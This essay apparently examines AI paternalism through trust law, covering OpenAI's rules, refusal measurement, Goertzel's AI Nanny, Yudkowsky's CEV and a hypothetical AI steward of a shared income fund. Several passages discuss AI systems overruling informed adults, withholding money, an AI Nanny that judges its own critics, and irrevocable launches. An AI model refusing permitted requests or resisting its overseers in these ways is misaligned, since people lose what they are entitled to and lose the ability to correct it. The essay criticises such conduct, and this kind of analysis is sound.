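OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out rules for the company's models, lists among its goals preventing serious harm to users or others and protecting OpenAI from legal and reputational harm. When ChatGPT refuses a request, apparently to protect the user, it may therefore be protecting OpenAI. A company that sells a service may consider its own interests more freely than a trustee may, but the user can't easily tell whose interests decided the refusal.

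OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, but not one it wants models to pursue autonomously. It wants models to follow a chain of command, partly because it values "human autonomy and intellectual freedom". This is closer to the obedience model than to the one Benthall and Shekman preferred. Obedience has limits, though, since OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* describes balancing users' autonomy against precautions to avoid facilitating harm.

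OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list five levels in the chain of command: root, system, developer, user and guideline. Nobody can override a root rule in a conversation. In October 2025 OpenAI added a root rule that discourages models from fostering isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant. An adult who understands the risk and wants that reliance anyway cannot turn the rule off. Like a spendthrift clause in a lawyer's standard form, it applies to everyone without any finding about the individual. It restricts her much less than a spendthrift clause restricts a beneficiary, though, because she can switch to another company's chatbot.

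OpenAI is more protective of teenagers. Since December 2025, its models are supposed to refuse to take part in dangerous activities or substance misuse with users aged 13 to 17, and to encourage them to involve parents or other trusted adults when serious risks arise. These rules restrain a whole class of people, as the old rule for married women did, but they stop applying to each person at 18.

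Under OpenAI's rules, an agent acting on a user's behalf may act only within a scope agreed with the user, including what it may spend, and should prefer steps that can be undone. Loyal Agents' *Loyal Agent Evals* takes a similar approach, with a contract that can include monetary limits and approved vendors. If Ana sets a limit of $500, the agent may not spend $600, but she still can, whereas in a trust the limit would apply to Ana herself.

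*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and character that Anthropic wants its Claude models to have, and the company uses the text in training. It differs from OpenAI's root rules somewhat as a discretionary trust differs from a spendthrift clause. A model with a caring character might interfere with Clara more or less than a rule would, depending on how much weight its values give to her own decisions.

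### Measuring how often models overrule people

Published rules show what developers intend, but models may behave differently. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) announced tests of how well models follow OpenAI's rules. A model could score well on such tests and still be paternalistic, if the rule it followed was overprotective. The tests by Loyal Agents are more relevant to paternalism, since they judge an agent against a contract that the user is party to.

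A measurement of paternalism would need requests that risk harm only to the person asking, sorted by whether that person is informed and capable of deciding. The overall refusal rate would reveal little. Suppose, with invented figures, that 900 of 1,000 requests come from informed adults and 100 from people in crisis:

| | Refusals to 900 informed adults | Refusals to 100 people in crisis | Overall refusal rate |
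|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 80 | 17% |
| Model B | 150 | 20 | 17% |

The two models refuse equally often, but Model B overrules more people who should decide for themselves and also helps more people to hurt themselves. Sorting the requests would be the hard part, because a person in crisis may write as calmly as anyone else. Testers would also have to separate refusals from warnings, because warnings leave the choice with the user.

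Even Model A wrongly refuses one informed adult in ten. When the model is a chatbot, this is a nuisance, because most of those 90 people can find the answer elsewhere within minutes. If the same system held their money and refused to release it to pay for surgery, they would have to go without the surgery or persuade someone to overrule the system.

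## Whether an AI could withhold resources on these grounds

Nobody has yet given an AI control of the money that a whole population lives on, but *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2018) describes an economy in which someone might. In that economy, machines far more capable than people do almost all the work. If world output grew to 50 to 75 times its 2017 level, 5% of it would give everyone $40,000 a year.

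Suppose an AI steward (an advanced AI that holds or allocates resources on which people depend) runs the fund that pays this income. It expects some adults to harm themselves with the money, so it holds the money back. A defence of withholding modelled on trusts would need six premises:

1. The resources are of a kind that a giver may hand over on terms.
2. The steward judges the choice in question better than the person does.
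3. Withholding does the person more good than harm, counting the loss of what she would have learned by choosing for herself.
4. Each refusal rests on inquiry and reasons, and the person can challenge it.
5. Somebody can end the protection.
6. Outsiders do not bear its cost.

American courts enforce spendthrift clauses mainly because the settlor owned the property (premise 1). The other premises are replies to complaints about trusts from critics, beneficiaries and injured people.

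Writers on protective AI have used other comparisons. In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, Goertzel (2011) compares his proposed system to a nanny who leaves once the children have grown up. Bostrom and colleagues mention the safeguards that protect children and adults with cognitive impairments. Neither work bases an argument on trusts, so the six premises are a reconstruction, not a position these writers have defended.

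### Refusals that protect other people

If a man asks the steward for equipment to make a contagious virus, the steward should refuse in order to protect other people rather than him. It doesn't need to own the equipment or know his interests better than he does, just as the police may take a bomb from a man who built it with his own money. Trust law adds nothing to this reasoning. Spendthrift trusts can even conflict with it, since Gene Lorance's trusts protected him at the expense of the man he had paralysed.

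Most of what Goertzel wants from an "AI Nanny" is protection of this kind. The system would be somewhat more intelligent than people, with access to worldwide surveillance and control of a large force of robots. It would block dangerous technologies for up to 200 years while people worked out how to create far more powerful AI safely. He argues from five premises:

- Nobody can practicably stop technology from advancing.
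- As it advances, small groups can do more damage with fewer resources.
- People will become less and less able to monitor the danger themselves.
- An AI Nanny would be much easier to build than a technology that could be relied on to bring about a good long-term future.
- A permanent or very long ban on new technology would be undesirable.

None of these premises concerns adults who misjudge their own interests. When Goertzel writes of protecting "us from ourselves", he means humanity as a whole, and most of the people whom a home-made virus would kill had no part in making it. His fourth premise is also open to dispute. LessWrong's *Nanny AI* reports an objection by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon that making such a system safe would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of building a friendly superintelligence.

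Protecting a person can be hard to distinguish from protecting others, because almost anything people do to themselves also affects others. Defenders of spendthrift trusts relied on this when they argued that a ruined heir would burden the public. A steward can check its motive by asking whether it would still refuse if all the harm fell on the person making the request. If it would, the refusal is paternalistic and needs all six premises to justify it.

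### Who owned the money first

Whether the steward may set terms depends on where the $40,000 comes from:

| Source of the income | Closest precedent | Terms the steward may set |
|---|---|---|
| Wealth the AI made and owns | A mother's gift in trust | Terms on whatever is truly a gift |
| Property people already own | Allotted land and Osage headrights | None without consent or a finding about the individual |
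| A common stock with no settled owner | The Osage mineral estate | Equal rules that protect the other owners |
| A fund people place under the AI themselves | Self-settled trusts and locked savings accounts | The terms they chose, for those who agreed |

Ana's mother could restrict Ana's income because she owned the fund it came from. An AI has no legal personality, so today the company behind it would own the fund and set the terms. But if a legislature let AI systems own property, and an AI steward built up a business honestly and paid for everything it used, its position would look much like that of Ana's mother.

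The resemblance weakens if people depend on the steward. Ana could refuse her mother's gift and live on her salary, but if machines do nearly all paid work, she may have no salary. Some of the money may also be owed to people rather than given to them. Bostrom and colleagues point out that creating superintelligent AI would put everyone at risk, including a girl in an Azerbaijani village who has never heard of it. They argue that fairness entitles her to a share of the gains.

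Her share would then be compensation, like the money an insurer pays into trust for an accident victim. If fair compensation came to $10,000 a year, the steward could claim a giver's right to set terms on only the other $30,000. Bostrom and colleagues do not discuss such terms, but by their argument a giver could restrict less of the money.

If the steward instead took over people's existing savings for safekeeping, it would be giving them nothing. The closest precedent is the United States' control of land and oil income that Native Americans already owned. The steward would need each person's consent, or evidence about that person that satisfied an independent judge, even if it was an excellent investor.

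Some resources, such as minerals on other planets, have no clear owner, and reaching them first would not obviously make the steward their owner. The most useful model is the Osage mineral estate, which no member could sell, though the Osage did own their oil. A similar rule against selling the capital would protect the other owners, including later generations. It would not justify withholding Ben's yearly income on the grounds that he spends it badly.

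Bostrom and colleagues also give a reason for leaving people in charge of their own shares. They think most people would prefer guaranteed power over their own life to a 10% chance of power over ten lives. People choosing rules for a shared pool of resources, without knowing who would run it, would therefore have good reason to keep control over their own lives.

People might also put a fund under the steward themselves, as Ana could put her own $1,000,000 in trust. This consent covers only the people who give it. If 70% of voters place everybody's money under the steward, the other 30% have not consented, and the steward has taken control of property they already owned.

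### Whether the steward knows better

An AI steward could consider Ana as she is now and revise its view next month, whereas a settlor has to predict an heir's character years ahead.

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) illustrates what a helper's better knowledge might allow. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses the diamond is inside, but his helper knows it is in box B. Giving Fred box A would not really help him. He has decided on box A, but what Yudkowsky calls his "volition" is for box B, because he would choose it if he knew the facts.

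Ben's offer to sell his payments for too little is the same kind of mistake, and a short explanation can correct it. Yudkowsky uses "distance" to describe how hard such an explanation would be. At a short distance, a person would readily agree once somebody explained. At a medium distance, the person would need long education and argument, and at a long distance they could not understand the conclusion. Yudkowsky thinks a human helper should stop at a short distance, because people predict one another unreliably and are too inclined to meddle. He says "that settles it" if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees.

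Yudkowsky does not extend this rule to a very powerful AI. Suppose a genie warns Fred that his wish is dangerous, and Fred angrily orders it to stop talking and obey. Yudkowsky sees little moral difference between shooting Fred and giving him a genie that would then grant the wish.

This is a direct argument for letting an AI overrule someone who has heard its warning, and it is convincing when the wish would kill him. It is less convincing for money, because the genie would carry out the fatal act itself, while a steward that pays Ben his income leaves the next step to him. Yudkowsky's reasons for restraint between humans also leave out Shiffrin's concern. If a decision about Ana's life is properly hers, an AI that predicted her perfectly could still wrong her by taking it over.

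Yudkowsky also suggested in his essay that an AI should need less agreement among people to rule out a narrow range of futures than to steer them into one. He was writing about humanity as a whole, and while revising the essay he decided that this rule did not belong in the AI's initial design. But it also helps in judging how much confidence an AI needs to refuse an individual. Stopping Ben from selling to one swindler rules out one bad sale and leaves him free to use his income in any other way. Refusing him money for anything except rent and food steers him into a single way of life, so the steward would need much better grounds.

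Yudkowsky's larger proposal was that an AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be, wherever those wishes agreed. LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* lists two main objections, that the system would be extremely hard to build and that human values might not converge. It adds that Yudkowsky considered the proposal obsolete almost as soon as he published it. Even within the proposal, he preferred a small set of rules that people could learn over an AI that managed the details of individual lives, so a discretionary trust for every adult would be nearly the opposite of what he wanted.

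Machine-learning systems often fail on inputs that are designed to fool them or that differ from their training data. In *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety*, Dai suspects that human values have similar weaknesses, so even a successfully aligned AI might corrupt them unintentionally. People may therefore choose badly in situations that no human has faced before. But the steward's evidence may also be unreliable, because a steward that learns what people want by observing them may have changed what they want. If Ana becomes timid after 20 years of cautious advice, the steward will observe that she prefers caution.

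A steward's errors would also be harder to escape than a parent's. If eight billion people each make one request a year and the steward wrongly refuses one in a thousand, that is eight million wrong refusals a year. Human trustees may be wrong more often, but they make different mistakes from one another. A steward that overestimated how much people need to save for old age could repeat that mistake for everyone.

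### When an AI can talk people into almost anything

The case for withholding is strongest if some AI systems become able to persuade almost anyone without comparable AI help to accept almost any deal. Bostrom and colleagues call such a system a "super-persuader" and suggest that a person's consent might then be valid only if she had a qualified AI adviser, or if an "AI guardian" assigned to protect her approved the transaction.

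Suppose a buyer uses a super-persuader to get Ana to sell 20 years of income, worth about $498,000, for $50,000. Warnings do not help, because the super-persuader can answer each one convincingly. She would pass any test of understanding, since she can describe the deal accurately and sincerely believes it is good for her, and her lawyer would have signed too. A steward that refuses to recognise the sale saves her about $448,000 and removes the buyer's reason to approach her.

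The best precedent for this is the English restraint on married women, which guarded against pressure from their husbands. A right to opt out would have weakened that protection, and it would weaken Ana's too, because a super-persuader could talk her into giving up her guardian before mentioning the sale.

Even a soft paternalist could accept this restraint, because a choice that somebody else has engineered is not fully voluntary. The restraint also would not insult Ana if it applied to everyone and nobody could resist such a system without help.

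This argument covers only deals that a persuader has promoted, so it does not let the steward refuse Ana money for a plan of her own. A guardian that can recognise expert persuasion may also be an expert persuader, so Ana needs protection from it as well. She would be safer if the guardian gained nothing from her decisions and could only block suspicious deals, while somebody else paid her income. Lawmakers could also ban super-persuaders, much as Parliament removed husbands' legal power over their wives' property, but the ban would be hard to enforce against sellers abroad.

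### What people lose when somebody else chooses

In an 80,000 Hours interview, *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe and a new approach*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that AI should leave some tasks to people. He says a well-designed machine would sometimes refuse to tie a person's shoelaces and tell them to do it themselves, as parents eventually do with a child. Such a machine would exist to satisfy human preferences, and Russell thinks people do not, in the long run, want to become feeble and dependent.

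Russell estimates that people have spent about a trillion person-years learning to be competent, because civilisation would otherwise have collapsed. He fears that this learning could decline quickly if machines remove the need for it. Whitworth (2025), in *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks*, reports that Russell keeps asking people to describe how humans might live well alongside a safe superintelligence, and that he says nobody has managed to do so.

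Russell's machine and a protective steward both refuse something for the person's own good, but the machine withholds its labour, which forces the person to act, while the steward withholds money, which prevents the person from acting. David may therefore learn bookkeeping if an AI declines to do his accounts, but he learns nothing about running a medical practice if it declines to release the money for his. Even refusing to help with a task is harder to defend for adults than for children, because an adult may have better uses for her time than practising a skill she does not want.

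Controlling a person's spending can save him much less if he would otherwise have learned from his mistakes. Suppose Ben wastes $12,000 of his first year's income and, as he learns, wastes a quarter less each year than the year before. Over 20 years he wastes about $47,800. If the steward controls his spending for the first ten years, Ben starts learning only in the eleventh and wastes about $45,300 in the remaining ten, so the protection saves him only about $2,500. If Ben never learns, the same protection saves him $120,000.

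The steward therefore needs to know how fast Ben learns. It cannot find out while it makes all his decisions, so it could start by giving him control of small sums. The case for protecting him is stronger when a mistake would kill him or ruin him for good, because he would have little chance to use what he learned.

Bostrom and colleagues argue that after enough growth, a tiny share of output could guarantee everyone a decent living. As the economy grew richer, the fund could more easily support Ben even if he wasted everything he had, so the steward would have a weaker case for withholding money from him. Some choices would still be irreversible, however much money was available.

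### Reasons, appeals and an end date

An AI steward could easily do better than the trustees who never visited Mark. It could talk to every recipient each week and notice when somebody stopped answering. The more it inquires, though, the less privacy people have. Goertzel's AI Nanny would draw on surveillance of the whole world, but a steward that only pays out money needs less information. It could ask for evidence when someone makes an unusual request, as a trustee may ask to see a beneficiary's accounts.

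Yudkowsky doubts that a powerful AI should explain itself. He thinks that arguing with humanity, or even displaying its reasoning, would harm people because they should develop their own philosophies instead of asking a machine for answers. That worry is reasonable for large moral questions but a poor reason for silence about a particular refusal. If Ana asks for $150,000 for an operation and the steward says no, she needs to know whether it distrusts the surgeon or has misread her medical records.

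Explaining a refusal to Ana alone may not be enough, because a very persuasive steward could make a bad refusal sound right. The steward should also have to explain its refusal to a court that can order it to pay and has its own AI adviser, built by a different developer. Goertzel would instead program the AI Nanny to be open-minded when thoughtful people suggest that it has misinterpreted its goals. The AI Nanny would still decide for itself whether they were right, and he concedes that it might misinterpret this instruction too.

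He would also program it to give up control within 200 years, which is longer than the family trusts in *Swan v Gibbs* could last. It would hand control to a more intelligent AI, not directly to people. Unless medicine greatly extended human life, nobody who had agreed to the arrangement would live to see it end. *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, a later journal version of his proposal, also considers an AI that would prevent runaway growth in machine intelligence forever.

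Yudkowsky expected the protection to end gradually. As people became wiser, their decisions would come to match their volitions, and direct votes would replace the AI's predictions of what they would want. This plan is weak because the AI would in effect decide when people were ready, as federal officials once decided which Native American landowners were competent. A fixed end date, or a vote that the AI did not supervise, would not depend on the AI's assessment of the people it controlled.

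Yudkowsky also wanted the programmers to be able to shut the AI down before its final launch, but he thought they would eventually have to launch it irrevocably. If an AI steward controlled incomes, people would need the off switch most after the launch, when they could see whom it was refusing and why.

### Who else would pay

If Gene Lorance had lived on a dividend that nobody could seize, Will Sligh would have gone unpaid, just as he would have under an ordinary spendthrift clause. A steward with a large fund could avoid this by compensating Sligh itself and recovering what it could from Lorance. If it left Lorance $18,000 a year to live on and took the other $22,000, it would need about 227 years to recover the $5 million judgment, even without interest. Sligh would be much better off, but the fund, and so everyone else who depended on it, would bear most of the cost of Lorance's drunk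 driving.

Refusals can also hurt people close to the protected person. If the steward stops paying Clara because she gambles, her children may go hungry unless it buys their food directly.

### Twenty years of income at once

Suppose Ana has no trust, only her dividend of $40,000 a year, and she asks the steward to pay her $498,000 now instead of the next 20 years of dividends. The steward may check that she understands the exchange and hasn't been talked into it. It may also make her wait a few months in case the request is impulsive.

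If Ana still wants the money, whether the steward may refuse depends partly on who owns it. The steward has no right to refuse if the income is her own property or compensation owed to her. If it comes from a shared pool, the other owners could object that she might collect 20 years of income in advance and die in the third year, but the steward can meet that objection by paying her somewhat less. If the income is truly a gift, the steward may be entitled to refuse, as Ana's mother was, but that would not show that refusing does Ana any good.

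The steward may still worry that she will spend everything and need support. It could keep paying her $18,000 a year and release the other $22,000 a year as a lump sum of about $274,000. If other people would have to support her once her money ran out, this condition protects them and is not paternalistic. In a very rich economy, supporting her would cost them a trivial amount, and the steward would have little reason to insist on the condition.

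Clara's request would need a different answer while her addiction governed her decisions. The steward could follow any instructions she had left while she was well, or else release the money in stages.

### A permanent change to one's own mind

Omar's wife has died, and he asks the steward to pay for a procedure that would permanently remove his ability to grieve. He can afford the procedure, so the steward's concern is the change itself.

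The usual test of whether Omar will regret the choice does not work, because the procedure would change the mind that judges it. He might be content afterwards whether or not he had chosen wisely. Dai's worry also applies, since people have no experience of making such decisions. If the steward wrongly makes Omar wait, he can have the procedure later, but nobody can undo it if the steward wrongly agrees.

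Suppose Omar has 40 years to live. Judged by his present values, the procedure would make each year better by 1 unit if he is right to want it and worse by 3 units if he is wrong. He has a 70% chance of being right. These figures are invented, but they show what a delay can achieve:

| Steward's response | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Pay now | (0.7 × 40) − (0.3 × 120) = −8 |
| Never pay | 0 |
| Wait two years, learn whether he is right, and pay only if he is | 0.7 × 38 = 26.6 |

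Waiting is best only because it provides information, so the steward should use the two years to offer Omar grief counselling, conversations with people who have had the change, and a temporary version of the procedure. If the steward only makes him wait, this calculation does not justify the delay.

If Omar is well informed and still wants the procedure after two years, a soft paternalist would let him have it. The answer is harder if the change would destroy his ability to make decisions. Yudkowsky asks whether an adult should be free to return to the mind of a six-year-old, and leaves the question open. Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that the law should not enforce a contract in which someone sells himself into slavery, because he would give up the freedom that justifies respecting his choices. The same reasoning supports refusing to turn an adult permanently into a child, but it does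 not apply to Omar, who could still run his own life if he no longer felt grief.

The effect of a refusal also depends on what the steward controls. If the steward only declines to pay, Omar can save his dividends and go to a clinic, but if it runs every clinic, its refusal amounts to a ban.

### A vote to dissolve the fund

Suppose the fund holds $1,000,000 for each adult and earns 4% a year, which provides the $40,000. The adults vote to dissolve it and divide the money. The steward thinks they will waste it and leave nothing for their children.

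Those are separate objections. If each voter has 40 years to live, the income for those years is worth about $792,000 today at the same 4%. The steward could pay that out and keep the remaining $208,000, which would grow back to $1,000,000 in 40 years for a next generation of the same size. Keeping the $208,000 protects people who cannot vote yet, so it needs no paternalistic justification. It also fits the rule in *Saunders v. Vautier*, which lets beneficiaries end a trust only if everyone with an interest can consent. The steward would need all six premises to justify keeping the $792,000 as well, because that would protect the voters from themselves.

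If only 60% vote to dissolve the fund, the fund can pay them out and leave the other 40% invested. The steward could not divide a power station like this, so one decision would have to apply to all the voters. Goertzel would strongly discourage his AI Nanny from doing anything that a "strong majority" would oppose if they knew about it in advance. If 60% did not count as a strong majority, the AI Nanny could keep the power station running against the wishes of most of its owners.

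The people who set up the fund might be appalled by the vote. Yudkowsky asks whether the past should have a veto over the future, and observes that much of modern life would horrify Americans of 1800, including changes people now regard as moral progress. The founders' disapproval is therefore weak evidence that the voters are wrong, and the restraint doesn't apply to the founders themselves.

The voters might instead keep the fund and dismiss the steward. The steward may be right that human managers will earn less, and it should say so before the vote. If the voters dismiss it anyway, it should hand over the accounts and assets, as a trustee must when a court replaces him with someone less able.
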